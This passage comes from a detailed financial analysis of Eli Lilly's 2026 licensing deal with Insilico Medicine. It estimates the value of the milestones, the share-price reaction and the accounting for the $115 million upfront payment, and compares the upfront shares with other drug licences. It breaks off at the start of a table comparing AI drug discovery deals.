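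The example's timeline may also be too short. It allows eight years from the start of Phase 1 to approval, while IQVIA (2026) puts the industry's median for clinical development at 10 years in 2025. A delay hurts a licensor because each payment comes later. It also leaves fewer years of royalties if they end when the patents expire, because the patents keep running during the delay.

### One drug or several?

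The deal covers several programs. Dividing the same milestones among more drugs makes Insilico's income steadier but does not, by itself, raise the average.

If the $450 million for approval depends on one drug, Insilico has a 4.7% chance of receiving all of it and otherwise receives nothing. Suppose the money is instead divided among five drugs, at $90 million each, with the same chance of approval for each. The average payout is $21 million in both cases, because Insilico has five times as many chances to receive a fifth as much. But with five drugs, the probability of receiving something rises to 21%, while the probability of receiving the full $450 million drops to less than one in four million. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results usually fall from the average, drops from $95 million to $43 million.

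This assumes that the drugs succeed or fail independently, but Insilico designed them with the same software, several may treat related diseases, and Lilly decides whether they continue. If Lilly cut its research budget or lost interest in a disease area, it could stop several programs at once.

Having more drugs also does not help if the success rates are wrong for all of them. *The Health of Nations Fund* simulates a $12.5 billion fund that invests in many drug programs. When every success rate was cut to 90% of its original value, the average yearly return to shareholders fell from 12.0% to 10.3%. When the rates were 10% higher than the original, the return was 13.1%.

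The number of programs can change the average indirectly, through the size of the early milestones. SRS Acquiom's *Life Sciences*, an infographic about company acquisitions since 2008, puts the mean milestone at $26 million for finishing preclinical work, $42 million for Phase 1 and $51 million for Phase 2. (SRS Acquiom represents the former owners of acquired companies and helps them collect later payments.) The first two figures are close to those in the example, but the example has only one drug. If Lilly's contract covered five drugs, each with these mean milestones, the early milestones alone would total $595 million. The sales milestones would have to shrink to keep the total at $2,635 million, and all the milestones together would be worth $167 million today, over three times as much as before.

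Expected royalties could also grow, reaching $122 million for five drugs that would each sell $2 billion a year if approved. Adding the $167 million makes the contingent payments worth about $290 million, more than twice the upfront payment. This case is optimistic because it assumes all five drugs already exist as molecules.

Some of the drugs do not start with a finished preclinical candidate, and a research program may never produce one. If the chance that it does is 50% and the work takes 18 months, the slower end of what Insilico claims, every later payment is half as likely and arrives 18 months later. The program is then worth 43% of one that starts with a finished candidate. If two of the five drugs existed at signing and three were still to be found, the $167 million would fall to about $110 million.

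The discount could be much steeper if Lilly picks novel targets. Zhavoronkov said on the August call that a project starting from a novel target has historically had a less than 1% chance of reaching approval. The 4.7% chance in the example is for a drug that already exists.

The real contract is probably closer to several programs, some still undiscovered, with ordinary early milestones than to a single drug with one set of payments. That makes $51 million look low for the milestones, and around $100 million more likely. The upfront payment would then be about half of the deal's expected value, depending on the royalties.

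### How much milestone money do sellers collect?

Payment records offer a check on all this, but the good ones cover acquisitions. There seems to be no comparable count for licences.

SRS Acquiom has the largest record of contingent payments. Its 2025 study, reported in BioSpace's *Just 9.5% of Life Sciences M&A Milestones Have Been Paid Since 2008*, covered 342 acquisitions with such payments. Of these, 198 were of drug companies, and the rest were of companies that make devices, diagnostics and research tools. Buyers had paid $9 billion of a possible $95.1 billion, or 9.5%. That percentage understates what sellers will eventually get, because many of the milestones were not due yet.

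A better measure leaves those out. Among drug companies, $34.8 billion of milestones had come due by mid-2025, and buyers had paid $6.5 billion, or 19%. SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) applies the 19% to the life sciences as a whole, but SRS Acquiom's *2025 Claims Info Sheet* (2025) limits it to drug companies, which fits the dollar amounts.

Fierce Biotech's *Average biopharma biobucks decline, while upfront deal payments rise* gives the number of events behind those dollars. The 128 drug-company deals with at least one milestone due had 609 such milestones between them:

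- Sellers met 136 of them, or 22%, and missed 443. Another 30 were pending.
- In 45% of the deals, the sellers had received no milestone money at all.
- In 5% of the deals, they had received at least three quarters of the maximum.
- Of the 136 payments, 56 came within two years of the acquisition and eight came after more than seven years.

In earlier editions of the study, the success rate rose from 31% in 2017 to 33% in 2019 and 34% in 2021, then dropped to 22% in 2023. Fierce Pharma's *Biotech investors collect a fraction of milestone cash* reported that sellers had received 24% of the milestone money in acquisitions made from 2005 to 2009.

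The 19% is too high an estimate for Insilico, which would collect $500 million of Lilly's $2.635 billion at that rate. In the worked example, Insilico collects 3.4% on average before any discounting, or 10% if the sales milestones are left out. The 19% is higher partly because many of the acquired companies presumably had drugs in human trials already, past the point where most candidates fail. Also, few sales milestones have come due, since a drug has to reach the market first. In the acquisitions where some of the money depended on sales of at least $1 billion, that part made up nearly half of all the potential milestones, according to BioSpace. When those milestones come due, the 19% could well fall.

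The sample is also limited to sellers that hired SRS Acquiom. Most of the money went to the ten best deals, so a company with one deal should not expect to receive the average. Sellers did particularly badly in late trials. Buyers paid $1.5 billion for Phase 3 results and kept $12.1 billion because of them.

### How much did the deal add to Insilico's share price?

We can estimate the deal's value from Insilico's share price without guessing the contract's terms. If investors learned on 29 March that Insilico would receive valuable new payments, its market value should have risen by roughly what they thought the deal was worth to its shareholders.

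Insilico closed at HK$57.20 on Friday 27 March, the last trading day before the announcement, according to RTTNews' *Insilico Medicine Strikes $2.75 Bln AI Drug Discovery Deal With Eli Lilly* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Insilico Shares Surge on AI Drug Development Deal with Eli Lilly* (2026) reports that the shares rose by as much as 15% at the opening on Monday, but they lost most of that gain by the close. Lin (2026), in *Insilico Medicine's Shares Drop After Founder Rebuts Eli Lilly Buyout Rumor*, reports a close of HK$56 on Tuesday, down 4.6% on the day. That puts Monday's close at about HK$58.70, which is HK$1.50, or 2.6%, above Friday's.

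To turn this into dollars, assume that Insilico had 570 million shares, an approximate figure; if the true number is 5% higher, so is every result. At 7.84 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar:

| | Gain per share | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's opening peak | HK$8.58 | $620m |
| Friday's close to Monday's close | HK$1.50 | $109m |
| Friday's close to Tuesday's close | −HK$1.20 | −$87m |

The gain in Insilico's market value by Monday's close was nearly the same as the $115 million upfront payment. If investors had treated the full $2.75 billion as cash already received, the shares would have risen by about 66%.

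A change in share price reflects the change in what investors expect, minus what the company gives up, so the gain of $109 million doesn't show that investors gave Insilico credit for only the upfront payment. Insilico handed over drugs that investors already valued and took on research work that costs money. The gain would fit payments worth $190 million, as in the worked example, in return for drugs and work worth about $80 million, but it would fit many other combinations equally well. Investors who bought shares at the flotation in December may also have been expecting a deal like this.

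The estimate also needs to exclude the general market's movement that Monday. Each 1% that Hong Kong shares moved changes the answer by about $42 million, so the deal added about $67 million if the market rose 1% and about $151 million if it fell 1%.

News of the deal may also have reached some investors early. The Financial Times had the upfront figure before Insilico published it. Zhavoronkov told reporters that the US Federal Trade Commission had approved the transaction in advance, so officials and lawyers also knew about it. Insilico's shares had jumped 13.7% on the Friday, when the Hang Seng index rose 0.38%. If that whole jump came from leaks, the deal added about $600 million over the two days.

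It probably did not, because drug stocks rallied across Hong Kong that Friday after strong results from Innovent and other companies. Finet, a Hong Kong financial news service, listed nine that rose between 6% and 21%, including the much larger CSPC, which gained 13.85%. Insilico's gain was unremarkable by comparison. Even the $600 million would be less than a quarter of the headline value.

On Monday, investors were reacting to Insilico's annual results as well as the deal, since both had come out on the same evening. A rumour that Lilly would buy the whole company may have pushed the price up until Zhavoronkov denied it. On Tuesday, after the denial, the shares ended below their level before the announcement, although the Hang Seng rose 0.15%, according to Radiocor's *Hong Kong share prices close higher on tech and consumer gains* (2026). During that session the shares were up 6% at one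 point and down 9.7% at another, a swing of more than $600 million in the company's value.

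## How much money has changed hands so far?

By the end of June 2026, Lilly had probably paid Insilico the full $115 million upfront and nothing else under the March agreement. Neither company has confirmed this, so the evidence must come from their accounts. In its August interim report, Insilico still said it was "eligible to receive" the money, but it used the same phrase for other deals.

### Insilico's first half of 2026

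| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $27.5m | $106.3m |
| Revenue from US clients | $21.9m | $95.9m |
| Operating cash flow | −$36.8m | $79.0m |
| Net profit | −$19.2m | $35.5m |

Insilico attributes its revenue growth mainly to upfront payments. It doesn't say who made them, but US clients account for 94% of the increase, and Lilly is the only American drug company among the new partners Insilico named for 2026.

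The cash figures also suggest that the $115 million came from Lilly. Without it, Insilico's operations would have used $36 million in cash, almost exactly what they used a year earlier. Customers owed Insilico only $4.5 million in unpaid bills on 30 June. Its usual credit terms are 30 to 60 days, so a bill sent when the companies signed the deal would have fallen due in late April or May.

On 29 April, a month after signing the deal, Insilico put $97 million into two money market funds. The money may have come from Lilly, though Insilico had started the year with $393 million in the bank, much of it from its flotation.

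### Why cash and revenue differ

A company can count a payment as revenue only as it delivers what the customer paid for. Until then, it records the cash it has received as a **contract liability** on its balance sheet. The company normally owes the customer work rather than a refund.

Suppose a buyer pays $100 million on signing, $70 million of it for an existing molecule and $30 million for three years of research. Three months later the seller has handed over the molecule and done a twelfth of the research. It has received $100 million in cash, but it reports $72.5 million of that as revenue and the remaining $27.5 million as a contract liability.

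Insilico's contract liabilities rose from $2.1 million to $29.2 million in the first half of 2026, because customers had paid in advance for work it still had to do.

Insilico recognised $105.8 million of its revenue "over time" and only $0.5 million at a single moment. Recognising a payment over time doesn't necessarily mean spreading it over years. Insilico says its revenue from upfront payments depends partly on its progress in handing over the licensed drugs. It presumably recognises this revenue as it transfers data, materials and know-how over weeks or months.

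### How much of the $115 million has Insilico earned?

Insilico does not publish revenue by customer, but its totals limit how much Lilly could have paid. If Lilly had paid in full by 30 June, all of the money would have been recorded as either revenue or contract liabilities.

- **At least $86 million was in revenue.** Contract liabilities for all customers came to $29.2 million, so Insilico cannot have deferred more than that.
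- **At most about $91 million was in revenue.** US clients brought in $95.9 million in total. That probably included a $5 million milestone payment for the cancer drug ISM9682, which Insilico Medicine's *Commercialization Roadmap Validated with Three-digit Million-dollar Revenue* (2026) dates to February.

If this inference is right, Insilico had booked 75% to 79% of the upfront payment within about three months and deferred the other $24 million to $29 million.

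The range is narrow because it leaves little room for payments from other companies. Beyond the milestone, it allows only about $5 million from other US clients and Lilly's earlier research agreement combined. Other partners could account for no more than about $5 million of the contract liabilities, although several signed deals in the same six months and may have paid in advance.

If the other US clients instead brought in $21.9 million, the same amount as all US clients did in the first half of 2025, only $74 million of the revenue came from the March deal. Even adding all the contract liabilities brings the total to only $103 million, so at least $12 million of the upfront payment would not have arrived by the end of June. A safer range for the amount booked is therefore $74 million to $91 million, with the upper end more likely.

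Either way, most of the upfront payment seems to have been for drugs that already existed. If it were a fee for several years of research, Insilico could hardly have earned three quarters of it by June. Insilico's cost of revenue, only $10.3 million for the first half, also fits this reading. The company attributes its higher profit margin to licensing, which costs less to deliver than research services.

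The research collaboration probably accounted for about a quarter of the $115 million, and not much more than a third. The share could be lower, since some of the deferred money may be for a handover that Insilico had not finished. Accountants also divide a payment according to what each part would sell for separately, which may differ from how the negotiators valued the parts.

### Would Insilico have made a profit without Lilly?

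Insilico would almost certainly not have made a profit without Lilly's payments. Without the $86 million to $91 million of revenue from Lilly, its net profit of $35.5 million becomes a loss of $50 million to $55 million, ignoring the small cost of earning that revenue. Even at the bottom of the wider revenue range, the loss would be about $38 million.

The first-half profit is better evidence that Insilico Medicine can sell a large licence than that its commercial model works, although the company told investors that the profit validated the model. Wen (2026) points out in *Insilico revenue soars* that revenue fell from $85.8 million in 2024 to $56.2 million in 2025, a year without big licensing deals. If Lilly has paid in full, at most $29 million of its upfront payment is left to support later results, so Insilico needs new deals or milestone payments to repeat its first-half results.

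On the August call, Zhavoronkov said he hoped the profits would last but that "time will tell", and Insilico Medicine declined to give a forecast. One executive said the company could keep up its current pace by selling drugs early, but would in some cases rather wait for a better price.

### A small payment for Lilly

Eli Lilly's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter reports revenue of $19.8 billion and research and development spending of $3.5 billion. At those rates, the $115 million upfront payment equals about twelve and a half hours of revenue, or three days of research and development spending. The full $2.75 billion, if it ever came due, would be less than two weeks' revenue.

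When Lilly buys rights to an unapproved drug that has no other use, it immediately records the cost as an expense called acquired in-process research and development (IPR&D). These charges totaled $584 million in the first quarter and $2,776 million in the second.

Lilly does not name Insilico in its financial notes for the first or second quarter of 2026. Eli Lilly's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter lists only two significant charges for 2026: $1,233 million for Orna Therapeutics and $909 million for Ajax Therapeutics. That leaves about $1.2 billion of smaller charges in the first half, more than enough to include the payment to Insilico.

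The companies announced the agreement two days before the first quarter ended, so Lilly probably recorded the charge in that quarter. If all $115 million went into that line, it made up a fifth of the quarter's total. But Lilly may have recorded the part for future research as ordinary research spending.

Lilly's cash payments fit this timing. In the first quarter it paid $204 million for in-process research, $380 million less than it recorded as an expense. In the second quarter it paid about $3,282 million, $506 million more than it recorded. Lilly evidently recorded some purchases in the first quarter and paid for them in the second, and the Insilico licence could well have been one of them. But the totals cover many transactions, so they don't prove that it was.

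### Where are the future milestones?

Future milestone payments do not appear in Lilly's accounts as a debt. For a purchase like this, Lilly records a milestone due before approval only when the event that triggers it occurs. If the first drug enters Phase 1 and a payment falls due, Lilly will add that payment to acquired IPR&D in the same quarter. Until then, it does not have to publish the schedule or estimate what the milestones are worth.

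The rules are different when Lilly buys a whole operating business. It must then estimate the value of any later payments at once, much as in the rNPV calculation above. Lilly's filings give its estimates for three recent acquisitions:

| Company acquired | Most that Lilly could owe later | Lilly's estimate of its value | Estimate as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verve Therapeutics, July 2025 | about $300m | $177m | 59% |
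| Kelonia Therapeutics, June 2026 | $3,750m | $1,765m | 47% |
| Centessa Pharmaceuticals, June 2026 | $1,542m | $402m | 26% |

By comparison, the estimates above of $51 million to $100 million for Insilico's milestones are only 2% to 4% of the maximum. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the drugs' stage of development and in the events that trigger payment. All three companies already had a drug in human trials. Lilly also classed $814 million of its $2.5 billion in such liabilities as current at the end of June, which normally means due within a year.

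The comparison shows that Lilly routinely puts a value on milestone payments like Insilico's. Lilly probably has a figure for Insilico's too, which it has no duty to disclose. The comparison does not show that these milestones are worth a quarter or half of their maximum.

### Insilico's record across all its deals

On the August call, Leah Liu of Insilico Medicine said that the company had realised $308 million by 30 June 2026 from agreements with a combined headline value of about $11 billion. The amount realised is about 2.8% of that headline value.

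This percentage is a poor guide to what Insilico will eventually collect, because nine of the 16 deals, worth $7.3 billion, date from 2026. SK Biopharmaceuticals signed the second largest, worth up to $2.5 billion, in June, and Insilico announced its $600 million agreement with Takeda in July, after the period that the $308 million covers. Milestone payments for late trials and sales could not have arrived yet.

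The share is about twice as high for the older deals, which have a combined headline value of roughly $3.7 billion. If the $308 million includes all of Lilly's $115 million, the older deals have produced at most $193 million, or 5.2%. Liu did not define "realised". If she meant revenue already booked, Lilly's part of the $308 million is smaller and the older deals' share rises to about 6%. Both percentages are slightly too high because other partners that signed in 2026 have also paid something.

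Even so, most of the money has come from upfront payments. The $130.3 million in upfront payments for seven earlier drugs and Lilly's $115 million add up to $245 million, or 80% of the $308 million. Milestones, research fees and the upfront payments from all other deals would total about $63 million, or perhaps $90 million if Liu was counting booked revenue.

The $5 million for ISM9682, due at the start of Phase 1, is one of the few milestones with a published amount. The worked example above assumed $25 million for the same event. Using $5 million instead and moving the other $20 million to sales targets would reduce the value of the milestones in that example from $51 million to $38 million. Lilly's contract has a much larger total and covers several programs, so its early milestones may well be bigger.

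Insilico has not yet received any royalties from drug sales. Liu said most of the company's deals carry royalties from the high single digits to the mid-teens. The 10% royalty in the worked example may therefore be less generous for an Insilico contract than the industry medians suggested.

### What has happened under the agreement since March?

As of 26 August 2026, Insilico had reported no milestone payment from Lilly, no new program and no change in the terms. Its interim report describes progress with four other partners. Stemline, TaiGen and Hygtia each have an Insilico drug in a Phase 1 trial, and Insilico has chosen a preclinical candidate for Hisun Pharmaceutical.

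Five months is too short for this to count against the Lilly deal, since none of the licensed drugs had reached human trials when Lilly signed. The joint research could produce an earlier payment if the contract, like some others, pays for the choice of a preclinical candidate. Insilico took eight months to reach that point for Hisun, but its average is 12 to 18 months. At that pace, a project begun in March 2026 would produce a candidate between March and September 2027.

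## Is 4% upfront low for a drug licence?

An upfront share of 4.2% is below the average for drug licences but within the usual range for early-stage ones. The $115 million payment is more than large drug companies usually pay upfront for preclinical drugs. The share looks low partly because the deal covers several programs, some of which had no molecule when Lilly signed.

### What buyers usually pay upfront

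J.P. Morgan's *Q2 2026 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report* (2026), which uses data from the drug-deal database DealForma, puts the combined headline value of licences announced in the first half of 2026 at $166.7 billion. Upfront cash made up 6% of that. By the end of September the total had reached $221.1 billion and the share was still 6%, according to a later J.P. Morgan update. At that rate, Lilly would have paid Insilico $165 million upfront, $50 million more than it did.

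Across the industry, upfront payments made up 10% of the combined headline value of deals in 2017 and peaked at 13% in 2019. The share then fell to 6% in 2022 and has stayed at 6% or 7% since. It fell because promised milestones grew much faster than upfront payments. Combined headline value more than doubled, from $124.1 billion in 2019 to $271.5 billion in 2025. Upfront cash rose only from roughly $16 billion to roughly $19 billion, calculated by multiplying each year's total by its share.

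Each of these percentages is the total upfront cash across all deals divided by their total headline value, so large deals count for more than small ones and the result can be far from what a typical seller gets. Suppose two sellers each receive $10 million upfront of a possible $500 million, and a third receives $400 million upfront of a possible $2 billion. The median upfront share is 2%, the average share is 8%, and the total upfront cash is 14% of the total headline value.

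One deal can dominate such a ratio. In obesity and diabetes, where Lilly's GLP-1 purchase would belong, the upfront share dropped from about 14% in 2025 to 6% in the first half of 2026, but most of the 2026 deal value came from AstraZeneca's agreement with the Chinese company CSPC. IQVIA's *Biopharma M&A mid-year 2026 update* (2026) puts that deal at $18.5 billion, including $1.2 billion upfront, and the whole category at $22.0 billion, including $1.3 billion upfront.

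The industry ratio also mixes preclinical molecules with drugs that are nearly ready to sell. For early-stage deals alone, Goodwin (2026) found that the upfront share rose from 1.5% in 2024 to 3.7% in 2025, while the median headline value rose only from $460 million to $470 million. The shares appear to be medians across deals, since the 2024 figures for upfront payments, development milestones and sales milestones add up to only 97.5%. Lilly's 4.2% is slightly above the 2025 figure. Goodwin counts only deals from its own practice, including some for medical devices, so the 2025 increase could partly reflect which clients signed deals that year.

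J.P. Morgan's figures for cancer drugs give a less flattering comparison. They cover licences that the largest drug companies signed between 2024 and mid-2026:

| Stage at signing | Median upfront payment | Median headline value | First as share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform or discovery | $51m | $1.0bn | 5% |
| Preclinical | $45m | $540m | 8% |
| Phase 1 | $80m | $1.3bn | 6% |
| Phase 2 | $100m | $1.2bn | 8% |
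| Phase 3 | $700m | $1.9bn | 37% |

The last column divides one median by another, so it only roughly indicates the typical share, and each preclinical figure is based on fewer than ten deals. Still, the share hardly changes before Phase 3, and Lilly's 4.2% is lower than any of these shares. Insilico's upfront payment was about two and a half times that of the median preclinical cancer deal, but its headline value was five times as large.

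### Is $115 million a lot for preclinical drugs?

Headline values can be inflated cheaply, so the upfront sum is often a better measure of what a buyer is willing to risk. J.P. Morgan's medians for all diseases cover buyers with a market value of at least $50 billion, and include any shares the buyer purchased as well as cash:

| Stage at signing | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
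| Platform or discovery | $42m | $45m | $62m |
| Preclinical | $45m | $75m | $40m |
| Phase 1 | $168m | $125m | $180m |
| Phase 2 | $150m | $180m | $363m |
| Phase 3 | $90m | $240m | $700m |

DealForma classifies a deal with several drugs by the stage of the most advanced one, which would make Lilly's deal preclinical. The $115 million upfront payment is nearly three times the 2026 median for preclinical deals and one and a half times the 2025 median. It is also almost twice the 2026 median for platform and discovery deals, which is a steadier benchmark because it covers 41 deals in six months. Across all stages and buyers, only 25 of the 91 licences announced in the first half of 2026 with a published upfront payment had one above $100 million.

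These medians are for whole deals, and Lilly may have bought more drugs than most buyers do. Insilico's accounts suggest that about three quarters of the upfront payment, or roughly $86 million, was for drugs that already existed. If there were two, Lilly paid an average of about $43 million each, which is close to the median for a preclinical deal. If there were four, it paid about $22 million each, well below that median. The drugs probably differed in value, and a once-weekly GLP-1 pill could account for much of the money.

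### Why broad deals have low upfront shares

The upfront share can fall even when the buyer pays more. Suppose a buyer licenses one preclinical drug for $40 million upfront and up to $500 million in milestones. The table shows what happens if the two sides add sales milestones, or add research programs that each bring the seller $5 million upfront and up to $500 million later.

| Deal | Upfront payment | Milestones | Upfront share |
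|---|---|---|---|
| One preclinical drug | $40m | $500m | 7.4% |
| The same drug with extra sales milestones | $40m | $960m | 4.0% |
| The same drug plus four research programs | $60m | $2,500m | 2.3% |

The extra $460 million in sales milestones nearly halves the upfront share, although the seller is slightly better off. Using the worked example's odds and timing, those milestones would be worth about $1.6 million today. In the last row, the seller gets 50% more cash on signing, but the upfront share falls by more than two thirds.

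Adding programs lowers the upfront share only when the new programs bring less upfront money per dollar of milestones than the existing ones. Research programs usually do, because there is no molecule to buy yet and the search may not produce one. Four more drugs on the same terms as the first would leave the share at 7.4%.

Two deals with Chinese sellers show the difference between licensing one drug and licensing many. IQVIA's *Biopharma M&A outlook for 2026* (2026) reports that Pfizer pays 3SBio $1.25 billion upfront out of a possible $6 billion, or 21%, for a single cancer drug. GSK pays Hengrui $500 million upfront out of a possible $12 billion for 12 programs, or 4.2%, the same share as Lilly's. The number of programs is not the only difference, because 3SBio's drug was already in human trials and a buyer would have paid more upfront for it anyway.

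The Lilly deal may also combine two quite different upfront shares. If the milestones were split equally between the existing drugs and the research, upfront payments of $86 million for the drugs and $29 million for the research would be 6.1% and 2.2% of their respective totals. The first share is close to J.P. Morgan's figures for early cancer drugs, and the second is similar to the share Lilly has paid upfront for research elsewhere.

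Puru Gaur, an analyst at the data company Evaluate, says in BioSpace's *No longer a bargain pool, Chinese biotechs command higher premiums* that American buyers of Chinese drugs increasingly license whole technology platforms with several preclinical candidates, and gives the Lilly–Insilico agreement as an example. This trend probably helps keep the industry's upfront share low.

### Do buyers pay less for drugs from China?

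Mark Lansdell of Evaluate told Fierce Biotech that Western companies licensing drugs from Chinese companies "were getting very good deals originally", but that Chinese companies are now bringing their upfront payments into line with those elsewhere. Evaluate's average upfront payment for licences between Western and Chinese companies rose from $52 million in 2022 to $172 million in early 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *After 230% deal size explosion, China is no longer the 'bargain basement'* (2026). PharmaVoice gives the average as $102 million in 2024 and $141 million in 2025.

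A rising average does not prove that the discount has gone, because the mix of drugs being licensed has also changed. Cui Cui, who heads Asian healthcare research at the bank Jefferies, told BioSpace that deals for early-stage Chinese candidates have become rarer since mid-2025. Buyers pay more for later-stage drugs wherever they come from.

J.P. Morgan's data on licences in which a large drug company paid at least $50 million upfront allow a comparison between China and other countries. They include the Chinese total and its share of all such deals and dollars. The averages below for other sellers are calculated from those shares and are approximate.

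| | Average upfront payment, Chinese sellers | Average upfront payment, other sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $106m | $270m |
| 2024 | $300m | $170m |
| 2025 | $270m | $300m |
| First half of 2026 | $440m | $150m |

Chinese sellers received much less in 2023, but there has been no consistent gap since. Four deals accounted for about $3.1 billion of the $4.4 billion that Chinese sellers received in early 2026: AstraZeneca's with CSPC, AbbVie's with RemeGen, Pfizer's with Innovent and Bristol Myers Squibb's with Hengrui. Without them, the average for Chinese sellers would be about $220 million, still above the average for other sellers. The comparison does not adjust for stage of development or the number of drugs, and the $50 million threshold excludes the cheapest deals, where a discount would be easiest to see.

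Any remaining discount may be in the royalties. BioSpace, citing Evaluate, reports that the average lowest royalty rate in Chinese deals fell from 7.1% to 5.5% in the first four months of 2026. Cui said some sellers would accept 2% or 3% in return for more money upfront. Most of Insilico's deals carry higher royalties than these, so it may have accepted less upfront from Lilly in return for a larger share of sales. This can't be confirmed without the royalty rates in the Lilly contract.

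It is also debatable whether Insilico's drugs count as Chinese, given the company's Hong Kong listing and Massachusetts address. BioSpace lists the $115 million among the year's largest upfront payments to China-based companies. On the August call, Insilico's Leah Liu also counted the company's licences among those "out of China" and called their sizes "pretty standard".

Whether the label affects the price depends on why buyers would want a discount:

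- If Chinese drugs are cheap because laboratory work costs less there, Insilico's could be too, since the company does its early preclinical work in China.
- If buyers doubt that Chinese trial results will satisfy American regulators, this should matter less for drugs that have not yet entered human trials.
- If buyers fear political restrictions, an office in Massachusetts may not help much. Some American lawmakers want to stop companies such as Lilly from sending money to Chinese drug developers, although the rules that the US Treasury was drafting in September 2026 would reportedly exempt most drug candidates.

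Chinese companies often keep the rights to sell a drug in China, but Insilico gave Lilly worldwide rights. A worldwide licence should cost more than one that excludes China, so the $115 million is slightly less impressive than it looks beside other upfront payments to Chinese sellers. None of this shows that Lilly got a discount because of where Insilico works, but the available averages are too crude to rule one out.

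### How does the deal compare with Lilly's other purchases?

The table includes four licences that Lilly signed in 2026 without presenting them as AI deals, and one acquisition.

| Seller | What Lilly bought | Opening payment | Headline value | Opening payment as share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insilico | Preclinical drugs and joint research | $115m upfront | $2.75bn | 4.2% |
| Innovent | Several cancer and immunology programs | $350m upfront | $8.85bn | 4.0% |
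| InnoCare | Research on up to five targets | Up to $100m, upfront and near-term | $3.35bn | At most 3.0% |
| Haisco | Research on up to five targets | Up to $87m, upfront and near-term | $3.05bn | At most 2.8% |
| AlzeCure | One drug project, apparently preclinical | $10m upfront | About $1bn or more | About 1% or less |
| Kelonia (acquisition) | A company with a drug in human trials | $3.25bn upfront | $7bn | 46% |

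InnoCare Pharma, a Beijing company that sells the blood cancer drug orelabrutinib, announced its agreement with Lilly on 24 September 2026. Its Hong Kong filing, *與禮來公司達成戰略研究合作及許可協議* (2026), describes up to $100 million in upfront and near-term payments, subject to conditions. Many reports gave the full $100 million as the opening payment, but only part of it is upfront, and InnoCare has not published the upfront amount separately. Development and commercial milestones could add about $3.25 billion, plus tiered single-digit royalties.

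InnoCare will look for compounds against up to five targets for Lilly, which did not license any existing InnoCare drugs. Yicai Global's *Chinese Cancer Drug Developer InnoCare, Eli Lilly Ink Deal* (2026) describes the targets as novel, and pharmaphorum's *Lilly forges $3.35bn alliance with China's InnoCare* (2026) notes that the partners have not named the diseases or the types of drug. InnoCare attributes the work to its own drug development platform and research experience, and its filing does not mention AI. Its chemists may well use AI tools, but the company did not promote the deal on that basis, so the deal is a useful comparison for Insilico's.

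InnoCare had agreed to a similar initial sum in October 2025 for much more advanced drugs. Zenas BioPharma, an American company, licensed orelabrutinib for multiple sclerosis and some other uses, along with two preclinical drugs. Yicai Global reports that InnoCare could receive up to $100 million in upfront and near-term payments, up to seven million Zenas shares, and milestone payments, for a total above $2 billion. Zenas is far smaller than Lilly and presumably had less cash to spend. Despite the Lilly deal's bigger headline value, InnoCare's Shanghai shares fell 10.6% on the day of the announcement, when the main Shanghai index lost 1.2%.

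Lilly's June 2026 agreement with Haisco has almost the same structure. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Haisco, Lilly Sign Licensing and Research Deal Worth Up to $3.054B* reports that Haisco will do the discovery work on up to five programs, and Lilly will take over at the safety studies needed for an IND. Haisco keeps the rights in China for some of the programs. Fierce Biotech's *Lilly locks in 5-program R&D pact with China’s Haisco* reports that the $87 million again covers upfront and near-term payments.

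Lilly was making agreements like these before the recent boom in Chinese licensing. In one with the biotechnology company Lycia, also for up to five targets, Lilly paid $35 million upfront and promised over $1.6 billion in milestone payments. The upfront share was about 2%.

Insilico received a larger upfront payment than InnoCare or Haisco, and its deal had a smaller headline value, so its upfront share was also higher. The obvious reason is that it had drugs to hand over. The part of its upfront payment that seems to have been for research, roughly $24 million to $29 million, is well below the $87 million and $100 million in the other two deals. However, it may cover fewer targets, and those larger sums include later payments.

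The research deals also allow a rough estimate of how many programs Insilico's milestones cover. InnoCare could earn about $650 million in milestones per target and Haisco about $590 million. At those rates, Insilico's $2.635 billion would cover four or five programs. The estimate is rough because payments vary widely between deals. Lycia's milestones come to only about $320 million per target, which would imply eight programs, while AlzeCure could earn about $1 billion from a single project.

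AlzeCure, a Swedish company, received the smallest upfront payment in the table. Nordic Life Science's *AlzeCure Pharma enters collaboration and out-licensing agreement with Lilly* describes AlzeCure's candidate, ACD680, as a drug meant to reduce production of a protein that forms plaques in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. Lilly gets global rights, and AlzeCure gets mid-single-digit royalties and possible milestone payments. Pinching (2026), in *Alzecure completes transaction with Lilly*, reports that the company had received the full $10 million by 20 August. Alzheimer's is an unusually risky field, which may explain part of the low price. Still, AlzeCure received less than a tenth of what Insilico did upfront, so Chinese companies are not the only ones to get small upfront payments from Lilly.

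Innovent received $350 million upfront, the most of the four other licensors, but it must also do the most work. It will lead the programs from discovery through Phase 2, while Lilly has the rights outside Greater China (Udar, 2026, *Lilly Signs US$8.85 B Oncology and Immunology Partnership with Innovent Biologics*). If Innovent pays for the early trials, some of the upfront payment would cover costs that Lilly bears under a licence like Insilico's.

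Acquisitions have much higher upfront shares. Kelonia's 46% is in line with an older journal study, *Value drivers of development stage biopharma companies*, which found that upfront payments averaged 51% of the price for preclinical companies, 43% for companies in Phase 1 and 80% for companies in Phase 3. The exact figures may be wrong, because the 43% falls outside the confidence interval printed beside it.

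Upfront payments are also larger in acquisitions. J.P. Morgan puts the median upfront payment by large drug companies buying preclinical companies since 2021 at $314 million, compared with $40 million to $75 million for recent preclinical licences. Owners who sell a company give up the whole company, including any drugs it later invents, whereas a licensor can sign another deal within months, as Insilico did with SK Biopharmaceuticals and Takeda. A buyer also cannot return a company as it can a licensed drug, so it has less reason to hold back most of the price until trial results arrive.

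In September 2026, Lilly agreed to pay up to $2.9 billion for Merida Bio without disclosing how much of that was upfront, according to BioPharma Dive. The publication estimates that Lilly has spent at least $31.5 billion upfront on acquisitions, twice as much as the next busiest buyer. The upfront payment to Insilico is less than 0.4% of that amount, so a shortage of cash does not explain the 4.2%.

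## How do the terms compare with other AI drug discovery deals?

Lilly paid Insilico more upfront than most buyers have paid in AI drug deals. The deal's 4.2% upfront share is about twice the usual figure for research collaborations with AI companies, but ordinary for a licence to an existing molecule.

The table below lists deals with published terms. An asterisk marks an opening payment that includes near-term payments or other fees, so the upfront share in that row is an upper limit.

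| Date | Seller and buyer | What the buyer got | Stage at signing | Upfront payment | Headline value | Upfront share |
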